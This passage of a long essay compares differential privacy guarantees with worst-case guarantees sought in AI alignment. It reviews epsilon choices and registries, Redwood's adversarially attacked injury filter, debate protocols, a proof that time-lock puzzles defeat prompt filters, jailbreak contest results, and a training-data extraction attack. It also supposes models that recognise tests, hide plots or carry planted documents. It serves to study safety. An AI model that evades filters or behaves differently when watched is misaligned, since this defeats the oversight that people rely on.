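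|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Chrome settings (RAPPOR, since retired) | one value of a setting | none listed | as long as the value stays the same | the user's browser |
| Apple, emoji suggestions | one user's reports in a day | 4 | one day | the user's device |
| Microsoft, app usage in Windows | one user's data in six hours | 1.672 | six hours | the user's PC |
| Google, Gboard next-word models | not stated in the list | 0.69 to 10.61 | training of one model | the user's phone |
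| Wikimedia, page views, July 2015 to February 2017 | 300 page views in a day | 1 | one day | Wikimedia |
| Wikimedia, page views, February 2017 to February 2023 | 30 page views in a day | 1 | one day | Wikimedia |
| Wikimedia, page views since February 2023 | one user's views in a day | 0.72 | one day | Wikimedia |

The two older Wikimedia releases have the same ε but protect heavy readers differently. Suppose a man opens 300 pages about a rare illness in one day. In the 2016 data, all 300 views count as one unit, so the release can raise a 10% suspicion about his reading to at most 23%. In the 2018 data, his views make up ten units, so the group rule gives him ε = 10, and the same suspicion could rise above 99.9%. Someone who opened 20 pages has the same protection in both releases.

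Values of ε are also harder to compare when they cover different periods. Desfontaines compares a system with ε = 0.2 for each day of a user's data with another that has ε = 3 for each month. The first better protects any single day, such as the day of a clinic visit. Over a 30-day month, though, its ε adds up to 6, so the second better protects the whole month, which matters more to someone hiding a long illness.

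Even the organisations' own figures can be wrong or easy to misread. A project to share smart-meter data from OhmConnect, an American energy company, reported an ε of 0.843, calculated by multiplying an ε of 6.8 by the share of customers sampled, 12.4%. That shortcut works only for small ε, and the formula for privacy amplification by sampling gives 4.72. Google once shared data on people's movements with researchers at ε = 0.66 without clearly stating that this figure covered only one user's trips between two particular areas in a single week. Readers could have assumed that it covered everything about a user. Other researchers pointed this out, and a clarification was published.

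A system can also have two correct values of ε. When Google collects new words from Gboard users, ε is 10 against someone who sees a phone's own report and 0.32 against someone who sees only the combined result. Both values apply to a single word. A user can contribute up to 60 words in 60 days, and simply adding the smaller value over all 60 gives about 19.

### How organisations chose epsilon

*Differential Privacy in Practice* (2019), by Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan, draws on telephone interviews from 2016 with 11 people who made these choices. They worked at seven organisations, which were all the ones the researchers then knew to be using differential privacy. Three were technology companies, and the others worked in government, telecommunications, energy and academic research.

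The interviewees had no common way to choose ε. Some ran simulations to find a value that kept the results accurate enough for the product. Others started from an earlier deployment and adjusted ε until their own results were as useful. One team started by considering an attacker. It estimated how often the facts it collected change, considered how likely repeated reports were to identify someone, and set ε to prevent that. Its results were more accurate than it needed, so it collected data from fewer people. By contrast, one interviewee called an overall ε of 0.1 "an arbitrary choice". Another organisation was considering values of 1, 2 and 4 over a year.

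Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan conclude that almost all the organisations put usefulness ahead of privacy, and that only the team that started by considering the attacker did the reverse. The Census Bureau's policy committee also put accuracy first. This choice can be reasonable, because nobody has a formula for the right ε, and a result too noisy to use protects people but nobody learns anything from it. But a demanding product team can raise ε until the guarantee is meaningless while the company still advertises differential privacy, which the three researchers call "privacy theatre".

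The interviewees also had trouble explaining differential privacy to colleagues. One described colleagues who were "unexcited by theorems" and wanted to see something working. Interactive simulations, in which people moved a slider and watched the noisy results approach the true ones, were more persuasive. Colleagues found the privacy budget hardest to accept, because it meant that analysts eventually had to stop querying data they still had.

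A newer study suggests that specialists now judge ε more carefully. Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025), in *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, showed 16 practitioners the details of 21 real deployments and asked them to pick good and poor ones. Most considered ε only together with its unit. One explained that a daily guarantee becomes meaningless if an attacker can watch the same user for long enough. Two wanted the full curve of ε against δ, because a single pair of values gives little information about the risk of an attack. Several also asked whether the data were worth publishing at all. But 14 of the 16 had doctorates, and the researchers recruited them through their own contacts, so ordinary product teams may reason differently.

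### Registries and federal guidance

Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan proposed a public "Epsilon Registry". An organisation would have to disclose seven things about each dataset:

- the ways in which one person's data can reach others
- the unit of privacy
- the ε for each item
- how fast the loss builds up over time
- the loss at which the organisation stops using the data
- the variant of the definition
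- the reasons for these choices

They expected few companies to disclose ε voluntarily, so they wanted a law like the rules on food labels. Disclosure takes a company little effort, since it must already know the value, and does not weaken anyone's privacy.

The existing public lists of deployments are voluntary. Desfontaines began his in 2021. Oblivious, a privacy start-up, began a registry in 2024 and developed it with OpenDP, an open-source project based at Harvard, which announced the public version in September 2025. In *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, Altman, Ayalde and colleagues (2025) counted more than 30 entries that December. A survey had already found at least 42 deployments in papers and blog posts, so the registry lacked some published cases. Organisations that publish nothing about their deployments are also missing.

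*Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (2025) reports that practitioners thought deployments with more published details looked better, which gives companies some reason to take part. But the practitioners also expected entries to attract scrutiny or trouble with regulators, and these risks are greatest for companies that have chosen a large ε.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards, has proposed hosting the registry. NIST (2025) published a draft plan in September 2025 and took comments until 5 December. *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments* (2026) scheduled the launch for about August 2026. Under the plan, an editorial board would check that entries are complete but would not judge the quality of the deployments. The group was still revising its paper in March 2026, according to OpenDP's *References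 and resources*, and it is unclear whether NIST met the August date. NIST belongs to the Department of Commerce, which has banned its statisticians from using noise, but the ban does not forbid a registry of deployments that use it.

NIST has also published guidance on how to judge claims of differential privacy, Special Publication 800-226. The 2023 executive order on AI gave the government 365 days to produce it. NIST wrote the draft mainly for federal agencies, but also for software developers and business owners. It released the final version in March 2025 (Werner 2025, *NIST Releases Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*).

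Organisations that follow the NIST guidance have to consider much more than ε. The main choices, according to *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a summary by the vendor Captain Compliance, are whether to publish results once or let analysts ask questions, and whether to trust a central data holder or add noise on each device. Organisations must also encrypt the raw data and control access to them. Rounding and other processing after the noise is added can bias the results, as it did in the census. The guidance has not produced agreed values of ε, and OpenDP still tells visitors to its registry that there are few recommendations for how to deploy the method.

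### How far machine learning adopted the definition

The claim that mainstream machine learning has adopted differential privacy is well supported as a statement about research. The 2006 paper that introduced the definition won the Gödel Prize, a leading award in theoretical computer science, in 2017. Two of the largest machine learning conferences have since given top awards to work on private training. NeurIPS gave one in 2023 to the paper on auditing with one training run, and ICML gave one in 2024 to the paper by Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini that objects to calling web-pretrained models private. Both papers are about whether privacy claims are justified, which researchers debate only once they have accepted the definition behind those claims.

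Open-source libraries support private training, and some companies have used it in finished products. Microsoft trained a feature that suggests replies to messages in its Office programs at ε = 4. Desfontaines cites a Microsoft blog post suggesting that the company uses this value as a standard for all its private machine learning, applied to each user's data over six months. Such a rule avoids negotiating ε for each product, and it specifies the unit of data protected and the period. Google has reported an ε "in the hundreds" for a model that helps Android users select text, but did not state the unit.

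For the large language models behind chatbots, the evidence is much weaker. A developer that pretrained such a model privately would have good reason to state ε, δ and the privacy unit in its technical report or system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks that many developers publish with a release. Google did so for VaultGemma, which has only a billion parameters. Desfontaines's list contains no pretraining guarantee for any leading chatbot. But it also omits VaultGemma, and Desfontaines calls the list almost certainly incomplete, so a model's absence is weak evidence that it wasn't pretrained privately.

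If a system card does not mention differential privacy, the developer may have trained without noise, or may have used differential privacy on some of the data without reporting it. Outsiders cannot tell which, and they cannot hold a developer to a guarantee it never gave. Private pretraining still reduces accuracy and needs a large amount of text, which are indirect reasons to doubt that leading models have such a guarantee.

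In Google's advice to businesses, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presents JAX Privacy, the library used to train VaultGemma, as a way for companies to fine-tune models on their own records. The stated threat is an attacker who tries to extract those records, not the web text used for pretraining. Machine learning has adopted differential privacy as its standard way to reason about private training, and some companies use it for keyboards, suggested replies and fine-tuning. No public evidence shows that it has become normal for pretraining.

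### Law, scandal and reputation

The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy because of a legal duty, but companies had more freedom. Google deployed RAPPOR in 2014 and Apple announced its system in 2016, both before the European data protection regulation took effect in 2018. Some of the people Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan interviewed said that engineers and researchers had pushed for the method, not the legal or privacy departments. One recalled that the privacy team suspected it would fail because it "sounded too much like magic". *A bottom-up approach to making differential privacy ubiquitous*, on Desfontaines's blog, similarly reports that in most deployments with a public account, small teams built a prototype, showed that it worked and then won approval from managers.

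Reputation also mattered, though it is harder to measure. Several interviewees said that their organisation had publicly put privacy first and needed a rigorous method to match. Tang and colleagues note that consumers may see Apple as competing with other companies on privacy. However, a company's reputation can benefit more from announcing privacy protection than from the protection itself. Apple gained credit for differential privacy in 2016, when nobody outside the company could say how much privacy its users were getting.

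There is little direct evidence that scandals caused companies to deploy differential privacy. The Netflix attack gave researchers a famous example, but Google deployed RAPPOR six years after Narayanan and Shmatikov published the attack. Erlingsson and colleagues explain that Google needed statistics to detect hijacked browsers, and that collecting the raw settings would have harmed users' privacy. Differential privacy let Google gather data that it would otherwise have had to forgo or collect with weaker safeguards. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Google and Facebook likewise used it to publish figures on how people's movements had changed.

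Almost all of these accounts come from organisations that adopted differential privacy, so they don't show how many others considered it and decided that the noise, the privacy budget or the work of explaining both to colleagues was too much trouble.

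## Worst-case guarantees proposed for AI alignment

Between 2016 and 2021, alignment researchers also asked for worst-case guarantees, mostly in essays. They disagreed about which cases a guarantee should cover and what should count as a failure.

### Accidents, searches and unacceptable behaviour

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which introduced many machine-learning researchers to alignment problems, mostly proposes goals weaker than worst-case guarantees. It describes an accident as a case where designers had an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system they built for it produced harmful results they did not expect. Failure therefore depends on intentions that the designers may not have written down. In the paper's main example, an office-cleaning robot may disable its own vision if its reward depends on seeing no mess, or knock over a vase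 if it is rewarded only for moving a box across the room.

Programmers can rule out some disasters one at a time, for example by making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too near the ground. This works if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, which is unlikely for a system that runs a power grid. Amodei and colleagues looked for a general formula against side effects, such as a penalty for changing the environment. If the penalty measures the distance from the starting state, the robot will also try to stop other people from changing anything. If it measures the difference from what would have happened had the robot stopped moving, it works badly for a robot carrying a heavy box, because stopping could itself cause harm. Another option is to limit the robot's control over its surroundings, measured in bits of information. By that measure, a button that cuts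 the power to a million homes counts as only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not.

The 2016 paper proposes that systems facing situations unlike their training data should often perform well, recognise when they are performing badly, and come with statistical assurances about how often they will fail. These goals concern frequencies under an unspecified distribution of new situations. The paper also lists worst-case performance as one of several possible criteria for training robots that learn by trial and error, but it reports no known tests of such methods with deep neural networks.

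A year later, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that a low frequency of failures can be misleading. In his fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), published by MIRI, a computer security expert describes a program that accepts one kilobyte of input. About 10¹⁰⁰ of its roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs make it misbehave. If a billion random inputs arrived every second, the program would not receive a bad one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understood the program might still find one. The expert wants a guarantee for every input that a search could reach, and she counts any input that makes the program behave in an unforeseen way as a failure. She adds that the search is what matters, whether or not a hostile person conducts it.

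Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to AI. When told that an AI left to improve itself overnight was unlikely to gain power very fast, he replied that safety should not depend on guessing the speed. He said designers should make the system stop after a fixed amount of improvement and wait for a programmer's approval, a guarantee that holds at any speed. He also says that an AI should never run a search that would hurt people if it found something.

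The dialogue recommends resting a claim of safety on as few assumptions as possible. For example, a programmer who stores passwords only in a scrambled form that is hard to reverse no longer has to assume that thieves cannot read the file. The entry on *security mindset* on the forum LessWrong adds that each assumption should be very certain and that the argument should end in a meaningful guarantee. In a sequel, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the expert says that developers cannot add robustness to a finished product. She estimates that developing a secure version of a new product takes at least 50 percent longer or two years longer, whichever is less.

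Yudkowsky gives no data for that estimate, and neither dialogue reports an experiment on AI. The argument is convincing when something searches for failures, as people do when they try to trick chatbots into giving forbidden answers. It applies to an AI's own behaviour only if the AI is in some sense searching for ways around its limits, and essays cannot establish that.

Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems* who was then at OpenAI, asked for a narrower guarantee in posts from 2018 and 2019. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* restates it. Christiano wanted a notion of "acceptable" behaviour that meets two conditions. People can be happy with any model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average, and requiring acceptable behaviour should not make the model's task much harder. Usefulness is then judged on average, but acceptability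 must hold for every input, including rare ones that never came up in training. The guarantee allows mediocre answers, but a single input that makes the model turn on its operators violates it.

Christiano discussed three ways to seek worst-case guarantees. Adversarial training searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and trains the model on them, but the search may miss an input that matters. Verification proves that a model has some formal property, which requires a formal statement of what is acceptable. Interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, might reveal the cause of bad behaviour before any input triggers it, if people understood the network well enough.

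Testers also cannot write some dangerous inputs in advance. For example, a model could behave well until it sees the factors of a number that nobody can yet factor. In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary only has to describe such a situation, and another part of the system estimates how likely the model would be to misbehave in it.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out in 2021 that people reason about the worst case for different reasons. They may expect an opponent to look for the weakest point, they may consider even one failure unacceptable, or they may find the worst case easier to analyse than the average. These reasons call for different guarantees. A guarantee against an opponent has to cover every input the opponent can produce. If even one failure is unacceptable, the guarantee only has to cover the inputs that will actually occur, though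 nobody knows beforehand which they are. A theorist who studies the worst case because it is easier to analyse tests a plan against imagined counterexamples, and one of these can be enough to reject the plan even if nothing like it would ever happen.

### The dispute over defining "aligned"

Christiano left "acceptable" open, and "aligned" has no agreed definition either. In 2018 he debated the meaning of "aligned" online with Wei Dai, a computer engineer. Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. Dai asked about an AI that usually infers its user's wishes correctly but fails to notice that the user objects to creating and mistreating simulated minds. Christiano answered that this AI makes a moral error but is still aligned, while an AI that secretly plots to kill everyone is misaligned. The second AI hides its plot because it knows that people would object.

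Dai replied that errors come in many kinds and sizes. Some must be so bad that nobody would still describe the AI as trying to do what the user wants, but he couldn't tell where Christiano would draw the line. He suggested a formal version in which an AI is X% aligned if, given unlimited computing power, it would achieve X% of the greatest value physically possible. Christiano objected that this gives no information about the AI that people would actually run, because real systems have imperfect models of humans and unlimited computing power would remove that difficulty. Dai answered that Christiano's own definition already left the difficulty out, as Christiano's verdict on the simulated minds had shown.

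Dai also feared that Christiano's use of "alignment" would lead to serious policy errors. MIRI used the word for a much larger set of problems, including how fast an AI might gain abilities, so a reader who had learned it from MIRI might think Christiano's favoured approach would solve all of them. Dai wanted Christiano to define the term formally, choose another, or add a disclaimer each time he used it. Christiano said he would happily adopt a formal definition without serious problems, but he knew of none. He thought definitions mattered less than progress on the problem and would be easier to write afterwards. Another participant wanted a definition between the two, under which an aligned system fails gracefully even when its developers did not foresee the failure.

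Simple formal definitions of alignment quickly run into problems. Under one candidate from decision theory, an AI is aligned with a person if, for every pair of options, it prefers the one the person prefers. This has the form of a worst-case guarantee because it covers every pair. But people's preferences are often inconsistent, so there may be no ranking for the AI to match, and a consistent ranking is even less likely for humanity as a whole. The AI and the person may also understand the options differently, and an AI with a crude picture of someone's wishes could match that picture perfectly and still be wrong about what the person wants.

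Christiano was right that a precise definition of the wrong thing can mislead, as k-anonymity did in privacy. But Dai's complaint is more serious for anyone who wants a guarantee. Christiano's definition concerns what a system is trying to do, while testers mostly see what it does, so researchers who disagree about whether a system made an honest mistake have no agreed way to settle it.

### Redwood Research's injury filter

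Researchers at Redwood Research worked around the lack of a definition by choosing a failure that ordinary people can recognise. Christiano suggested the project, and Daniel Ziegler, who led it, discussed its background in an interview, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022). Christiano divides alignment into two problems, overseeing behaviour that is hard for people to judge and avoiding catastrophes, and the experiment addressed the second.

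*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) uses a language model that reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth. A second network, the classifier, estimates the probability that the new sentence describes someone being injured. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and tries another, giving up after 100 attempts. A "catastrophe" occurs when a sentence describing an injury gets past the classifier.

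The definition of injury had to be precise enough for paid contractors to apply. A sentence counts if, on the most natural reading, it introduces a new injury to a living person or animal, or reveals that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would have expected. The injury must have begun by the end of the sentence and be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death count as injuries. A separate document covers other edge cases.

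The researchers first trained a classifier on 166,210 labelled examples from fan fiction, then collected three kinds of attack. Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored as safe. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, paraphrased these to produce more. Finally, contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and listed replacements that would lower it. For each new classifier, the researchers replaced ordinary examples with attacks, keeping the total the same. Attacks made up about 11% of the final training set.

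| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious sentences missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated injuries per 100,000 sentences that the system lets through | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Harmless sentences rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time for a contractor to fool the classifier, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

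The system was reliable on ordinary stories mainly because its threshold was so strict. The final classifier rejected any sentence to which it gave more than a 0.18% chance of containing an injury. This barely affected the quality of the stories. Raters preferred the filtered sentence to the unfiltered one 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. About 2.4% of unfiltered sentences contained an injury, and the filter cut that rate roughly a thousandfold. The classifier without adversarial training had already done nearly as well, and the difference between the two was well within the margin of error. Ziegler and colleagues warn that so strict a threshold may reduce quality in other tasks. A story can continue in many harmless ways, whereas a user who asks a factual question may need one particular answer.

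Even this low rate is far from a guarantee. At 2.2 per 100,000, a system that wrote 100 million sentences would let through about 2,200 injuries. Much lower rates are hard to measure by random sampling, because showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one sentence in a million fails takes about three million labelled sentences with no failures. The labels must also be right. Two people labelled each of the 100,033 test sentences, and they disagreed about 391 of them, far more than the two or three that the classifiers missed. They disagreed about 10.2% of the adversarial examples. The definition of injury was clear enough for ordinary stories, but attackers pushed towards cases where people disagreed about what it meant.

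Adversarial training did make attacks slower. Ziegler's conference abstract (2022) reports that attacks without tools took three times as long, but the longer version of the paper gives a factor of 2.2, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 3.5. The remaining failures also seemed milder. One researcher rated ten examples per classifier without knowing which classifier each came from. The worst example against the original classifier was about a character who had lost a hand, and the worst against the final one only implied that somebody's father was dead. Still, a determined attacker could easily spend the 44 minutes that contractors needed.

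The researchers soon became much less positive about their results. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, published later in 2022, says that they "fell well short" of their aim, a system that never produced an injury as far as they could tell. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random stories. After publication, a team member spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to let it through. The team said that their first announcement had been too positive and added a note to it.

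One explanation is that the team had asked contractors to drive the classifier's score as low as possible, so the contractors wrote borderline cases and the classifier never trained on the worst ones. The team also updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the final tool, which let contractors reuse the same few tricks. The team suspects that the classifier learned to recognise the style of these attacks without becoming more reliable elsewhere. The classifier was also small. When only scores above 50% counted as injurious, it judged more than 99% of the held-out rewrites harmless, although people had labelled most rewrites injurious.

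Redwood Research also came to doubt its choice of task. A classifier can miss an injury because it doesn't understand the sentence, so using a larger model might improve the results without revealing much about alignment. By contrast, the disasters that worry the team most, such as an AI hacking the data centre it runs in, require great skill, and a capable system can avoid them by not attempting them. The team concluded that a project that makes many mistakes won't easily achieve robustness, but that their results say little about a better-run project on a more suitable task. That seems fair, but it means that the experiment most often cited for worst-case training in alignment did not achieve its guarantee or show that one is impossible.

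### Debate with a weaker judge

Other researchers looked for guarantees they could prove as theorems. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge who knows less than either. A debater who makes a false claim has to support it with further claims, and the opponent can choose which of these to challenge. The argument therefore narrows to a claim simple enough for the judge to check.

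They analysed the idea with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources needed to solve them. The analysis assumes that the judge can carry out only calculations of moderate length. If one adviser presents a case, the judge can reliably settle questions whose answers have a short proof, a class called NP. If two perfect debaters oppose each other, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, which most theorists believe is far larger. PSPACE includes the problem of deciding who wins some complicated board games, where the answer may have no short proof. The result covers every question in the class and every strategy a dishonest debater could use, and failure means that the judge reaches a wrong verdict.

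Perfect play is a strong assumption, because the honest debater may need an astronomical amount of computing. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed protocols in which an honest debater needs only a moderate amount, even if the opponent uses exponentially more. They assume that the right answer can be supported by an argument whose steps the judge could check.

A dishonest debater can get around this with an obfuscated argument, a long series of plausible steps of which at least one is wrong, without knowing which one. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false and still be unable to find the error, so a challenge to any one step will probably fail. In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a protocol in which one debater breaks a claim into smaller ones and the other only has to estimate how likely each of these is to be true. The first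 debater then disputes one of the estimates, and the debate continues on that point. The honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent, provided that the answer is "stable", meaning that small errors in these probabilities would not change it. Nobody has shown how many of the questions that matter for AI safety meet this condition.

The theorems also assume that the judge is reliable on small questions, but people are not always reliable. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with language models that debated questions about a story the judge could not read. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help. That is a large gain, but it is an average over sampled questions, and the judges still got about one in eight wrong.

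### World model, specification and verifier

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out the most ambitious scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In this scheme, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model. People can check the proof without trusting the AI. The scheme also allows weaker versions of each part, including proofs that a harmful event has at most a certain probability.

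For an insulin pump, the world model would describe how a patient's blood sugar responds to food and insulin, and the specification might require blood sugar to stay within a safe range. The verifier would have to prove that the pump's controller keeps it there for every sequence of meals the model allows. If a fever changes how the patient responds to insulin and the model doesn't account for fevers, the proof would still be correct, but it would not guarantee the patient's safety.

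Critics focus on the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody can describe bodies, societies or economies accurately enough for a strong proof to hold in the physical world. Supporters reply that a model can allow for uncertainty, and that engineers already verify chips and some flight software against limited models. Both points are sound, and they suggest that the scheme suits narrow control tasks much better than general-purpose assistants. The specification is also harder to write for general-purpose systems. A pump's specification may be a range of numbers, but for an AI that answers any question and carries out tasks on a computer, someone would have to write a general formula for harm, which Amodei and colleagues had looked for without success.

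### A proof about the limits of filters

The strongest recent theorem in this area is a negative result about filters, which are separate programs that screen a model's prompts or answers, much as Redwood's classifier screened sentences. Sarah Ball, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues published it in July 2025. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a kind of encryption that anyone can open with a fixed amount of computing that can't be sped up by using more machines. An attacker hides a forbidden request in such a puzzle. The model has enough time to open it, but a filter that must run much faster than the model does not, so the filter cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one.

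"On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment" proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no efficient prompt filter works. It also describes a natural setting in which filtering the model's answers is just as intractable. The paper concludes that developers cannot make a model safe with outside filters alone and must also work on the model itself.

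The theorem proves that such models exist, not that every model is like this or that ordinary attackers could use the method. A filter with as much computing time as the model could also open the puzzle, but it would roughly double the computation needed for each answer. The adversary is a user who wants forbidden content, so the proof covers misuse but not a model that pursues its own aims. Within those limits, it is a worst-case result with a precise threat model, which is rare among positive results about alignment.

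### What developers report instead

Developers mostly publish measured failure rates and the results of attacks by hired testers. Anthropic's work on "constitutional classifiers", filters trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, is typical. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in early 2025 that 86% of 10,000 automatically generated attack prompts succeeded against an unprotected model and 4.4% against a protected one. Human testers had spent an estimated 3,000 hours on an earlier version without finding a single method that worked on most of the forbidden questions. In a public contest that February, one participant found such a method, which showed that the earlier search had not been exhaustive.

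Some researchers now want developers to present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators of nuclear power and other hazardous industries already ask for safety cases, and OpenAI made a proposal for AI safety cases in 2026. The argument may contain a proof but doesn't have to, and its conclusion concerns one system in one setting.

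In 2025, Marie Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, sketched a safety case based on debate for an AI that does research inside an AI company. The case rests on four claims: that the AI has become good at the debate game, that being good at the game makes it mostly honest, that it won't become much less honest once in use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors. Because of the fourth claim, the sketch does not apply where a single failure would be a catastrophe, which is the situation Christiano and Ziegler had in mind.

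## Does the difference in definitions explain the difference in adoption?

A census office can publish a limit on privacy loss that holds for every person it counted, while developers of general-purpose AI models mostly publish failure rates from tests. The simplest explanation is that privacy researchers had an exact definition and a clear threat model, which alignment researchers lacked.

In the lecture *Pinky Promise or Ironclad?*, Szyller (2026) draws a similar contrast between promises that users must take on trust and strong guarantees. His example of such a promise is "We aligned it. It won't leak." OpenAI had said it removed personal details from its training data, but in 2023 researchers got ChatGPT to print names, email addresses and phone numbers by asking it to repeat the word "poem" forever. Szyller counts differential privacy as a strong guarantee because it holds against any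 attacker with any outside knowledge, and because the publisher can choose ε. He wants machine learning to have guarantees that people can combine, quantify, formally verify and audit.

The table compares differential privacy with the guarantee that alignment researchers have looked for.

| | Differential privacy | A guarantee against unacceptable behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the guarantee | an algorithm that processes data | a trained model, perhaps with filters around it |
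| Cases covered | every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set of outputs | every input the model could receive |
| Attacker | anyone who sees the output, with unlimited knowledge and computing power | users who search for bad inputs, and possibly the model itself |
| Adjustable parameter | ε and δ | a permitted failure rate |
| Composition | privacy losses add up by proven rules | failure rates add up, but acceptable answers can combine into something harmful |
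| Mechanism | noise scaled to sensitivity, with clipping in neural networks | none known for general-purpose models |
| Refuting a false claim | an attack that beats the limit on error rates | an input that produces too many unacceptable answers, if people agree that they are unacceptable |

### An alignment guarantee in the same form

The definition below is an illustration made for this comparison, not a proposal from the alignment literature. Let M be a model whose answers are partly random, and for each input x let U(x) be the set of unacceptable answers. Call M δ-acceptable if, for every input x,

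Pr[M(x) ∈ U(x)] ≤ δ.

An input here means everything the model receives before it answers, including the earlier conversation and any documents.

This definition has several useful properties. Anyone can choose a stricter or looser δ. Over k answers, the probability of at least one unacceptable answer is at most kδ, so a model with δ = 10⁻⁶ has at most a 1% chance of giving one in 10,000 answers. A false claim about δ is also easy to refute. If a tester sends the same input 100 times and five of the answers are unacceptable, δ is at least about 2%, with 95% confidence.

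Adding up the risk of each answer covers less in alignment than in privacy, because it counts each answer separately. A user might ask 20 innocent questions whose answers together explain how to make a poison. Alignment also has no counterpart to the post-processing theorem. Differential privacy limits what anyone can later learn from an output, but a person can put an acceptable answer to harmful use.

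The larger difficulty is U(x). A language model's probability of giving any single answer is easy to compute by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so nobody can directly add up the probabilities of the unacceptable ones. Even with unlimited computing power, a developer would not know which answers to include, because people know unacceptable behaviour mostly by example. Redwood Research defined one kind of failure, injuries in stories, and its labellers still disagreed on about a tenth of the adversarial examples. Privacy researchers never had to list harmful outputs, because their inequality covers every set of outputs.

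An alignment researcher could try the same trick and compare M with a weaker model T that people already trust. For every input x and every set S of answers, the definition would require

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T(x) ∈ S] + δ.

With this definition, nobody has to list the bad answers. But if T solves a certain research problem one time in a million, then at ε = 3, M can solve it at most about 20 times in a million, apart from δ. The definition rules out the improvement M was built to provide. Differential privacy does not have this problem because it compares an algorithm with the same algorithm run without one person's data, and one person hardly affects a useful statistic.

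Some harms do fit differential privacy's comparative definition. If somebody plants one malicious document in the training data, differentially private training limits its effect on every behaviour, harmful or not. At ε = 2, a behaviour that would have had a one-in-a-million chance without the document has at most about a seven-in-a-million chance with it, apart from δ. With 100 such documents, the factor is e²⁰⁰, which is too large to limit anything. Alignment researchers mostly worry about behaviour that comes from the training objective or from the data as a whole, and removing one document does not remove that behaviour.

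No one knows how to bound a model's behaviour on the worst input. In private training, clipping limits each example's influence even if the trainer doesn't understand the network. A similar step for behaviour would limit how much an input can change what the model does, but a useful model has to respond very differently to different inputs. A developer can reach δ = 0 by making the model refuse everything, just as a census office can reach ε = 0 by publishing pure noise. The Laplace mechanism also gives the census office the exact amount of noise to add for any larger ε, but developers have no similar rule for a model that answers some requests.

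Tests on sampled inputs can bound a model's average failure rate but not its failure rate on the worst input. Suppose a model always fails on one input in ten million and never fails otherwise. It has a 74% chance of passing three million random tests, but its δ is 1 because some inputs always make it fail.

In alignment, the trained system may also be the adversary. In differential privacy, the algorithm follows its code, and the attacker works only with what it releases. An alignment guarantee must also hold if training has produced a model with aims its developers did not intend. Such a model might recognise tests and behave well only in them. A private program with a bug in its noise does not behave better when an auditor runs it. The alignment definition covers this case, since "every input" includes inputs that don't look like tests, but test results would be poor evidence that the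 model satisfies it. The model could also choose bad answers that human judges wrongly accept, so mistakes in U(x) would no longer be random.

### Fairness criteria that conflict

If precision were enough for adoption, the several exact definitions in algorithmic fairness research should have spread in the same way. The news organisation ProPublica concluded that COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of people rated high-risk in each group went on to reoffend.

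Both claims were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains why with one equation:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends, v is the share of its members rated high-risk who reoffend, and m is the share of its reoffenders who are not rated high-risk. In the Florida data that ProPublica used, p was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. If v is 60% and m is 35% for both groups, the equation gives false positive rates of 45% and 28%. Because p differs between the groups, these rates can be equal only if v or m differs too.

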